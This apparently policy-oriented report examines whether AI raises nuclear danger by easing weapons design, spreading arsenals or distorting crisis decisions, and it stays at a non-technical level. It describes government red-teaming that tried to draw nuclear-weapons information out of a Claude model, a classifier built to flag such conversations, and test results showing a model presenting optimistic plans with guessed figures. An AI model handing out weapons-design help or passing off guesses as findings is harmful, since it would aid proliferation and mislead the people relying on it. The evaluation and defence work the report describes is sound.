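# AI-Assisted Weapons Design, More Nuclear-Armed States, and the Risk of Accident and Escalation

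## Nuclear weapons, deterrence and the argument to be tested

A nuclear weapon is an explosive device that gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei, or from splitting some nuclei and fusing others. Nine states have such weapons. The United States built the first in 1945 and is the only state to have used them in war, against the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Artificial intelligence (AI) may help someone without a bomb to build one, and it may change how states that already have bombs find targets, interpret warnings and make decisions in a crisis. Warnings about AI and nuclear war often treat these as a single risk, but the evidence for each is different, and either could turn out to be false even if the other is true.

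### Material, weaponization and delivery

A state that wants a usable nuclear weapon needs fissile material, weaponization and a means of delivery. The fissile material is either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. A state has to enrich uranium in industrial plants, or irradiate it in a reactor and then extract plutonium from the spent fuel, and both routes require specialized equipment and usually years of work. Weaponization is the work of turning that material into a deliverable weapon. It includes designing the device, making its other parts, gaining confidence that the weapon will work, and fitting it to the means of delivery, which is normally an aircraft or a missile, based on land or at sea.

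A state may have fewer nuclear weapons than its fissile material would allow. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that North Korea has produced enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads and has assembled perhaps 60. Israel has enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons and probably keeps about 90, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*. Israel keeps fewer weapons than it could make partly because it has a limited number of aircraft and missiles to carry them, so such a gap need not indicate technical difficulty.

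### The nine arsenals

The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Usable" warheads are those in military stockpiles, and "deployed" warheads are the usable ones already on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | First test | Usable warheads | Of which deployed | Total with retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
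| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 280 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 120 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 12 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | not known | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| All nine | | 9,745 | 4,012 | 12,187 |

Some entries look more precise than they are. The American figure starts from numbers that the US government has declassified, most recently in 2024, whereas Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The small deployed figures for China and India are particularly uncertain. Russia and the United States hold about 83 percent of the usable warheads, and the growth of China's arsenal will not soon change that. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would equal only about a quarter of the Russian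 or American stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

A country that hosts another state's nuclear weapons is not nuclear-armed if the other state keeps custody of them. The United States keeps custody of the roughly 100 to 120 bombs it stores at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy and a few other allied countries, so the hosts do not count. The president of Belarus claimed in December 2024 that his country held dozens of Russian weapons. Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public evidence of them as of January 2026, and weapons under Russian control would in any case leave the number of nuclear-armed states at nine. A state with nuclear latency, meaning the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly if it decides to, does not count either, because it has not yet built one. A terrorist group with a working weapon would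 count as a nuclear-armed actor, but no such group exists.

### Deterrence, warning and command

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive the first attack. States therefore put missiles on submarines, on mobile launchers and in hardened silos to secure a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. Counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities, threaten that capability.

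When both sides can retaliate even after being attacked first, neither has much reason to launch quickly. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or fears that the other will. The fear matters as much as the gain, because a government that expects to lose its missiles within the hour may fire them first, even if it never wanted a war and its expectation is wrong.

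Early warning is the detection of an attack while the missiles are still in flight. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars then track the incoming objects. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes less. In that time a leader may consider launch on warning, which means launching nuclear forces on a report of attack, before any weapon has landed. This saves silo-based missiles from destruction on the ground, but the decision depends entirely on the report being correct. To guard against false reports, Russia and the United States use two independent methods of detection to confirm an attack before they authorize retaliation.

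China appears to be moving the same way. According to a US Defense Department assessment cited by Kristensen and Korda, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command center in three to four minutes. The purpose seems to be a stronger second-strike capability. It would also give Chinese leaders a decision they did not face when they kept nearly all warheads in storage and planned to ride out an attack. Worldwide, 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

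Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, communications and locks through which a leader learns of an attack, decides on a response and gets the order to the forces. It has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must fire when the leader orders it, even after an attack on the capital, and they must never fire otherwise. Pakistan, for example, probably stores its warheads apart from its missiles, which makes a mistaken launch less likely but a quick response harder.

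### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The main legal barrier to new arsenals is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify, as the US Department of Energy's *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021) explains: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, the five commit to pursuing disarmament, and every party may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

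Each non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty must also conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an independent organization linked to the United Nations. Safeguards are technical measures the agency uses to check that states do not misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force (IAEA, 2025). Of these, 144 had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

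Inspectors mostly watch material. The stated aim of the agency's model agreement, as quoted by the lawyers' association IALANA, is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material." This focus makes sense because every nuclear weapon needs the material, the plants that produce it are hard to hide, and inspectors can weigh and sample what passes through them. Inspectors can observe far less of weaponization, because much of the design work takes place on computers and a state can do it without moving any material that the agency counts. If AI helps with design, it helps in the part of the process that inspectors see least, while the production of fissile material stays about as visible as before.

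How much inspectors can see depends on their access. The IAEA's director general told its board that the agency stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of the fighting there, and that by early June it had carried out only one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026).

By late 2026 the wider framework of restraint had weakened too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). President Trump declined a Russian offer to keep observing the central limits, and no negotiations on a successor are under way, as Daryl Kimball notes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False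 Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The NPT's obligations remain in force, but its five-yearly review conference closed on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. A reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons had already been dropped from the draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Usable warheads rose by about 130 during 2025, the ninth yearly increase in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). That figure overstates how many were added that year, because Russia accounts for 91 of them, largely as a result of Kristensen and Korda revising their estimate. China, India and North Korea account for the other 40. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed to hold a dialogue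 on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps or limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Moscow and Washington still carry out risk-reduction measures negotiated during the Cold War, but China has hardly any such arrangements with the United States, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026).

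### Four kinds of unwanted use

People often say "accidental nuclear war" when they mean quite different things. Four need separate names, and the examples here are invented.

- A nuclear accident is an unintended event involving a nuclear weapon or its delivery system, such as a crash, fire, mishandling or launch by mistake. Example: a bomber with two warheads aboard catches fire while refueling.
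- Unauthorized use is use of a nuclear weapon by people who have it in their hands but not the authority to use it. Example: a missile commander who thinks the president too timid fires without an order.
- Inadvertent escalation is escalation caused by a deliberate act whose author did not expect it to escalate. Example: a state bombs radars to protect its pilots, not knowing that its enemy needs them for nuclear warning, and the enemy launches.
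- Deliberate escalation is a step up in violence that its author takes knowingly. Example: a government that is losing a conventional war explodes one weapon over the sea to force a ceasefire.

A launch on a false alarm is hard to classify, but it belongs with inadvertent escalation because the leader means to respond to a nuclear war and in fact starts one. The launch is neither accidental nor unauthorized, since the leader deliberately gives a valid order. The faulty sensor behind the alarm is a technical failure. If somebody catches the error in time, the episode is a near miss, an event that could have led to a nuclear explosion or nuclear war but did not. Delegation raises a similar difficulty. If a president has authorized submarine captains to fire if the capital is destroyed, a captain who fires because he wrongly concludes that it has been is acting within his authority but on a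 factual error.

These distinctions matter because a remedy for one kind of event may not help with another. Fire-resistant warheads reduce the harm from a crash. Coded locks hinder a rebellious unit officer but not a president who has received bad information. Inadvertent escalation is hardest to prevent where nuclear and conventional forces share bases or sensors. India's strikes in May 2025 hit Pakistani bases that SIPRI considers likely to have nuclear-related roles.

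### The argument in five premises

The case that AI increases nuclear danger comes to this:

1. AI removes an obstacle that matters to building a nuclear weapon.
2. Removing that obstacle produces more nuclear-armed actors.
3. More nuclear-armed actors mean more nuclear accidents.
4. More nuclear-armed actors make crises less stable.
5. AI-assisted targeting and crisis advice add risk whatever the number of actors.

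Premise 1 depends on the words "that matters." The usual measure of AI's contribution is uplift, meaning how much more an actor can achieve with AI than without it. Uplift matters little on a task that was never an obstacle. For example, the user of a program that answered every question about weapon physics would still lack fissile material.

Premise 2 is a claim about political choice. A government may be able to build a nuclear weapon and still decline because it trusts an ally's protection, values the NPT or fears an attack on its facilities before the weapon is finished. Making the weapon easier to design would not remove any of these reasons.

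Whether the two premises about numbers are true does not depend on whether AI had any role in the new arsenals. Either premise can also be true without the other. A new nuclear power might handle its warheads carelessly, yet deter its rivals and be deterred by them well enough that its crises stay calm. Another might store its weapons with great care but face a neighbor tempted to destroy them before it builds more. Unauthorized use fits best with premise 3, since it depends on custody and control inside one state, and inadvertent escalation fits with premise 4.

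Premise 5 can hold even if no machine launches missiles by itself. Governments have found that scenario fairly easy to disavow, according to Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, which expects AI to affect militaries through organizations and their routines. Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries about shorter decision times and about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 60 specialists, adds the concern that AI might find previously hidden forces, weaken a second-strike capability and put pressure on its owner to use the weapons before losing them. The same specialists saw much less risk in some other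 applications and thought that AI could also improve intelligence analysis. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from a Washington research institute, says the danger depends on the role left to humans, on whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and on whether it favors attack or defense.

It is uncertain how far any of this has gone. Kristensen and Korda report a working assumption that AI in nuclear command systems mainly serves maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and stays out of targeting, launch authority and crisis advice. Secrecy makes that hard to check. For now, premise 5 is more a forecast than a description of what armed forces have done with AI.

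Some of the premises can be true while others are false. If premise 1 is false, AI's technical help gives no reason to expect new nuclear powers. Premises 3 and 4 would then have no connection with weapons design, though they could still be true of states that get the bomb by older means. If premise 1 is true but premise 2 is false, AI's help still gives no reason to expect new nuclear powers, although it may speed up work in the laboratories of existing ones. If only one of premises 3 and 4 is false, the argument from spread can still rest on the other. Premise 5 does not depend on the rest. It could be true even if no tenth state ever acquired nuclear weapons, and it would also apply to a tenth state if one did.

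An argument that needs several claims to be true is less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose, purely to illustrate the arithmetic, that someone assigns a probability of 50 percent to premise 1, 50 percent to premise 2 if premise 1 holds, and 80 percent to at least one of premises 3 and 4 being true if new nuclear powers appear. The argument from spread then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20 percent. That could still be far too high, given what a nuclear war would do, and the calculation leaves out premise 5.

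## Whether AI removes a real obstacle to building a first nuclear weapon

Uplift is the help AI gives beyond what an actor could get elsewhere, such as from textbooks, search engines, published papers and hired specialists. A correct chatbot lecture on nuclear fission gives a student little if the library holds the same lecture, but a government may gain a great deal from a sound answer to a question that only a few hundred people in the world could answer. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) use "uplift" only for help to novices and "raising the ceiling" for improving the work of skilled people. Both kinds of help matter for nuclear weapons, because a state building its first weapon will usually have capable scientists before it starts.

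A bomb project fails if any necessary part fails, so the value of help with one part depends on how likely the others are to succeed. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1 percent chance of getting fissile material and, if it gets some, a 50 percent chance of making a working device. Its overall chance is 0.5 percent. If AI raised the second figure to 90 percent, the overall chance would rise to 0.9 percent. For a state with an 80 percent chance of producing the material, the same improvement would raise the overall chance from 40 to 72 percent. Both would be 1.8 times as likely to succeed as before, but the state's chance would rise by 32 percentage points and the group's by only 0.4.

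How much time a state saves by designing a weapon faster also depends on how long the rest of the project takes. Suppose a state needs six years to produce its nuclear material and two years to design the weapon, and does both at once. Halving the design time would not give it a weapon any sooner. If it already had the material, halving the design time would save it a year.

### What stops a terrorist group and what stops a state

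Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, such as equations, measurements, drawings and computer code. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing, and written instructions convey it only in part. An experienced machinist, for example, may hear that a cutting tool is about to spoil a part but be unable to explain how they can tell. A bomb project needs both kinds of knowledge, as well as fissile material, the industrial capacity to manufacture to a high standard, and enough secrecy to finish before somebody intervenes.

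| Obstacle | Terrorist group | State without the bomb | What AI could plausibly supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit knowledge | The basics are public, but members may not understand them | Has physicists and engineers, but few or no weapons specialists | Much of it |
| Tacit knowledge | Little chance to practice | Grows over years in the state's own laboratories | Advice when something goes wrong, but no practice |
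| Fissile material | Has to steal or buy it | Has to produce it or divert it from civilian use | None directly |
| Industrial capacity | Almost none | Varies widely | Better planning and fault-finding, but no plants |
| Secrecy | A small group is hard to find until it seeks material | Large plants are hard to hide | Fewer specialists to recruit, with the plants as visible as before |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Lackner and Kara (2025) write that a terrorist group probably couldn't build a modern nuclear weapon but might be able to build a crude device using public information. They therefore regard access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck.

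A state, by contrast, can make the material itself if it has money and time and is willing to endure sanctions or air strikes. Dozens of states have universities that train nuclear physicists and companies that do precision engineering. But such a state has no one who has worked on a nuclear weapon, and it can't easily hire such people without attracting notice. AI could matter most as a substitute for these specialists.

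### The case that AI can replace scarce experts

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that large language models may soon substitute for skilled weapons personnel and even reduce the need for tacit knowledge. They point out that this doesn't require a model built for weapons work, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to make general models good at mathematics, coding and science.

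Models have improved quickly since they wrote. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum field theory, none of them about weapons. A leading expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and a physicist from a neighboring field considerably longer. Each problem has a definite answer that is hard to guess and can be checked automatically. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a standard set of software tools, solved 49 of the 50 without human hints, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. It seemed at first to have gotten several more wrong, but the specialists then found errors in their own solutions, and the system's answers proved correct.

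Chandra and colleagues also ran the test without internet access. GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Many of the problems depend on formulas from earlier papers, so the models had evidently learned much of the research literature and could apply it to questions they had not seen. A state with competent physicists in the wrong specialties could make good use of such a system. Its physicists could ask as many questions as they liked without the state having to bring in foreign experts.

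Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come closer to testing whether AI can replace specialists, though in biology and for a beneficial purpose. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), a report of test results published with the models, describes the exercise. Five teams, each with expert help in using the model, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had only general microbiologists. Anthropic reports that the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but that the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

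These results are strong evidence that AI can offer a would-be nuclear power more than a textbook can, but they fall some way short of showing that AI can develop a weapon. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as applying known techniques to extend a known result, and they note that a clear-cut calculation comes late in scientific work, after someone has chosen the right question. They found current systems poor at changing direction when a problem turns out to be too hard. The only problem that every system failed was to find the equation behind a given curve, which the team compares to a researcher's task of finding the physics behind slightly imprecise data. Engineers who build and test hardware face that kind of task all the time. All the problems could be solved on a computer, without making a physical object.

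The biology exercise also ended with a written plan. In separate trials, Anthropic's expert testers found that Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and that some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors than those who didn't, which favors a state with good scientists over a group with none.

### The reply that material is the bottleneck

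One objection to the idea that AI removes a real obstacle is that the physics of the bomb is public and eighty years old. The designers of the first weapons did their calculations in the 1940s with mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. Pakistan and North Korea both tested their first weapons long before language models could help, so a shortage of computing or expert calculation did not stop them.

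The Manhattan Project gives a rough idea of where the effort goes. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution history of American nuclear spending edited by Stephen Schwartz, attributes more than four fifths of the project's cost to the two sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs, took about 4 percent, so even a large saving on design would have made little difference to the total. A modern state would not repeat every wartime expense, and enrichment technology has improved greatly since then.

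Libya bought enrichment equipment from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and received documents on weapon design along with it. When Libya gave up its program in December 2003, it had no working enrichment plant, and its officials told the IAEA that they had nobody competent to evaluate the documents. An AI model might now help with the evaluation, but it would not have got an enrichment plant running, and Libya could not use the design without enriched uranium.

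The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) reaches a similar view. The Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, held workshops in 2025 with nuclear security experts and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research institute. It concluded that a malicious actor's main bottleneck is access to nuclear material rather than hazardous knowledge, and that physical barriers and long-established security practices make the nuclear field safer from AI misuse than biology or cybersecurity. It expects AI to be more an "accelerant" of existing threats than a source of new ones.

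The workshops covered the protection of civilian materials and facilities but not weapons development, because outsiders can make little progress on that without classified information. The Frontier Model Forum's conclusion about the bottleneck therefore reflects what nuclear security specialists already believed, not a test of how well AI helps with design. The Forum's members also have a commercial interest in reassuring findings, although the update treats AI-assisted theft of nuclear material as a serious possibility. If AI made theft easier, it would reduce the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material, which the Forum's reassurance depends on.

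The bottleneck argument is weaker still for a state that already has fissile material or can produce it. A government with a stock of highly enriched uranium has solved the hardest part of the problem, and the remaining delay comes from weaponization. The number of months it needs to build a bomb may then depend on the design work.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to find out how hard the design work was. Over the life of the project, it hired three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive that would give a small country real influence abroad. They could use only unclassified information. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know what the next country to try could achieve.

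The physicists had a library, access to a computer and a salary. They could not experiment with explosives or nuclear material, so they described each experiment they wanted in writing, and the laboratory's weapons staff told them what the result would have been. The project ended in April 1967 after about three person-years of work. The laboratory's summary report, declassified with many passages blacked out, indicates that its experts considered the design credible.

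This result weakens the claim that AI would remove a major obstacle for a state. In the 1960s a few young physicists could design a weapon on paper in about three person-years, without classified information. Any state able to produce fissile material can also find three good physicists. If AI cuts the design work to three months, the state saves a few salaries, and perhaps two years if the design was holding up the program.

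But the physicists did not have to enrich uranium, machine a part, build a delivery system or hide from an intelligence agency. Weapons staff also answered their questions with reliable experimental results, whereas a real newcomer would have to run the experiments itself and risk accidents and failed measurements. The exercise showed that competent people could design a bomb on paper, but not how long they would have needed to build one.

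The experiment is also weak evidence about terrorists, because its recruits had doctorates in physics. A doctorate takes years, and most people who attempt one don't finish. A group without such physicists might gain more from AI than Livermore's recruits would have, since a model could do part of the physicists' work. The group would still need fissile material and have to complete every practical step the experiment omitted.

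### Whether weapons skill can be lost

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and studied the history of early bomb programs for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers told them that computer models never settled every question and that good decisions took judgment, which people acquired over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, the skill would be partly lost. A country that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent much of the work, even if it had the old documents.

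Early history gives them some support. Soviet spies obtained detailed information about the American bomb, and several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Yet both countries took longer to get from deciding to build a bomb to testing one than Los Alamos took from its opening to the first test. If a bomb program needed mostly written information, they should have been faster. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skill, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium during those years. The delays fit the view that material is the bottleneck just as well.

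When the United States began refurbishing one type of warhead in the 2000s, it found that it could no longer make a material it had produced in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency recovered the ability, but doing so delayed the work and cost tens of millions of dollars. So even the world's richest weapons program can lose a skill, though people with enough resources can also recover it.

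Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so they have little access to skills that nobody has put into words. A model can suggest why a part might be failing inspection, but somebody still has to make the next part, measure it and notice what has changed. Over many rounds, the model's suggestions might help people learn these skills faster, especially if they can accurately describe what they see. Nobody knows how much faster, and the physics results of 2026 do not measure it.

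The need for tacit knowledge is also a weaker barrier to a first bomb than MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews may suggest. The designers they interviewed worked on compact, efficient warheads for an advanced arsenal, and a newcomer can accept a much cruder weapon. The states that persisted long enough acquired the skill, including poor and isolated North Korea. Inexperience slows a program and makes early failures more likely, but it has rarely stopped a determined state permanently.

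### What specialists expect

Bajema and Zarka consulted weapons specialists in a year-long study published by the Vienna center and funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The study began with a literature review and interviews, continued with a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and ended with a workshop on near-term scenarios. For each kind of weapon, the survey covered research, acquisition of materials and equipment, production, weaponization and delivery. Respondents rated statements on a scale and could add comments or skip questions outside their field. Each core question on nuclear weapons received 20 to 42 answers, mostly from the United States and allied countries.

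Bajema and Zarka summarize their findings on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility." Most respondents agreed that specialized AI trained on good data could help with simulation and modeling. They expected only modest help from general chatbots and doubted that AI would do much for the most sensitive parts of the work. Many thought AI might help run enrichment plants more efficiently, though scarce data and the complexity of the process would limit the gains. AI would speed up actors who already had expertise and resources much more than it would help those without them. The interviewed experts often said that an actor who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers.

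The published summary gives no percentages, so a reader can't tell whether "most" means 55 percent or 95. With 20 to 42 answers per question, modest differences between questions would mean little. The respondents gave informed opinions about a future none of them had observed. Material has always been the main concern in their shared professional background, which may have shaped their answers. The agreement among this study, Lackner and Kara's paper and the Frontier Model Forum's update is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be, because the Vienna center published two of them and helped run the workshops behind the third.

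Part of the reasoning is also out of date. Bajema and Zarka's argument, published in September 2025, relied heavily on AI's tendency to invent plausible errors and its need for large amounts of relevant training data, which are scarce or secret for nuclear weapons. A year later, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered almost all of 50 unpublished physics questions, including questions in narrow specialties. Lack of access to classified data is probably a smaller handicap for a model that can work out an answer from published physics. Bajema and Zarka wrote that AI's role could expand dramatically if models mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology, or if robots took over hands-on work. The first condition is now much closer to being met than the second. Their point that AI cannot produce uranium or plutonium is unaffected.

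Bajema and Zarka are less clear about which states would benefit most. They expect the largest gains to go to states with strong technical expertise, but they also suggest that AI may do more for countries newly seeking nuclear weapons than for established powers, which have already perfected their designs. These claims are compatible if the main beneficiary is a technically advanced state that has never built a bomb. The history points to the same kind of state. It has engineers who can use and check the advice, but no experienced designers who could already provide it.

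Premise 1 is therefore weak for terrorist groups, since AI does little to remove their main obstacle. It is more plausible for an advanced state that has fissile material or is close to having it. Even there, AI would probably only help an already feasible project finish faster, with fewer people and fewer failures. No state is known to have wanted a bomb and had the material, but given up because it could not work out a design.

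### The nuclear classifier

Direct tests of AI models could improve on these inferences, and the US government has run some. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that in April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the American stockpile, began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. The tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed it was the first time anyone had used such an advanced model in one.

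After a year of these tests, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed the NNSA to share it with Anthropic, which turned it into the classifier. They tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, because the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled the prompts properly, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

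In the test that Anthropic announced in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so nearly three quarters of the prompts must have been harmful, leaving roughly 80 harmless ones. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4 percent.

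That uncertainty matters because almost all real conversations are harmless. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when Anthropic applied the classifier to part of its traffic. The classifier flagged conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

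Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety. She considers the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon to be security theater, according to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, and that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

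She is right that the test didn't show whether Claude's answers would have brought anyone closer to a weapon. The 96 percent accuracy measures only how well the classifier recognizes a kind of conversation. But a model without secrets could still be harmful, because the Livermore physicists succeeded without secrets too. Their success suggests a different objection to the classifier, that capable people could work out the design knowledge it is meant to protect decades before AI.

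The classifier also covers only the models of companies that choose to use it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where no company can observe the conversation. Such models are less capable so far; the two that Chandra and colleagues tested solved 27 and 21 of the 50 physics problems with internet access. Other developers could adopt the classifier, but the government's role in it became uncertain in early 2026. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use, and that by March the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA, was reviewing all its contracts with the company.

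### Nuclear risk in the system cards

The NNSA's findings about the models themselves might show whether Khlaaf is right, but they are secret. Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) that it does not run its own nuclear evaluations, that it receives only high-level results from the NNSA, and that it does not publish those results. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons but listed nuclear and radiological risks among subjects for further research.

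The 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 summarizes its weapons findings under two thresholds. One covers helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the other covers new weapons of those kinds. On the biological side, Anthropic reports that experts rated the model's help from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Neither threshold covers nuclear weapons, which may mean that the company considers the danger small, leaves the matter to the government, or both.

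Another threshold, closer to the case of an advanced state, covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields that affect international security. Weapons development is one of the examples given. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not reach this threshold, because AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own AI research and the model could not yet replace the company's senior researchers. Both reasons concern AI research, which takes place mostly on computers, and Anthropic gave no estimate for a weapons program.

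## AI in the weapons laboratories of states that already have the bomb

The nine states that already have nuclear weapons are the best placed to use AI in weapons design. They have fissile material, experienced designers and, in nearly every case, records of their own nuclear tests, so they do not face the barriers a new nuclear state would. Even if no other state acquires nuclear weapons, AI could change which weapons these nine build, how quickly they build them, and how much they check them first. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, because it publishes more about its weapons laboratories than the others do. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of American warheads, Sandia designs most of the other parts, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees all three.

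### Simulation in place of testing

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. Its designers now rely on data from more than 1,000 earlier tests, on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and on computer simulations that they check against both. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S. Has Enough Nuclear Weapons to Destroy the World* reports that Rob Neely, who coordinated Livermore's simulation work, said in 2019 that people would have laughed 20 years earlier at the idea of fielding a new weapon without a test.

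Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes the W87-1, a warhead for a future land-based missile, as the first modern warhead made entirely of new parts. The laboratory expects to certify the warhead (formally declare that it will work as required) without a nuclear test. Although the parts are new, the design is based on nuclear components that the United States tested in the past, as SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization* notes.

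Simulations of this kind are slow even on El Capitan, Livermore's supercomputer, which can run about 3,000 standard three-dimensional problems in a day but only 170 high-resolution ones. A surrogate model is a faster substitute: a neural network trained on many runs of the full simulation to predict the result from the inputs. It produces a result almost at once because it doesn't solve the physics equations. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), the NNSA's plan for AI in weapons simulation, reports surrogates up to 1,000 times faster than the full calculation, with limited loss of accuracy.

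The simulations needed to train a surrogate model reduce its speed advantage. Ahrens and colleagues say training usually takes tens of thousands to millions of examples. Producing 30,000 would occupy El Capitan for ten days at standard resolution and nearly six months at high resolution. A designer comparing five variants would therefore do better to simulate them all, but searching through a million requires a surrogate. Surrogates are also most reliable for designs similar to those in their training data, so they are better suited to modifying a familiar warhead than to designing a very different one.

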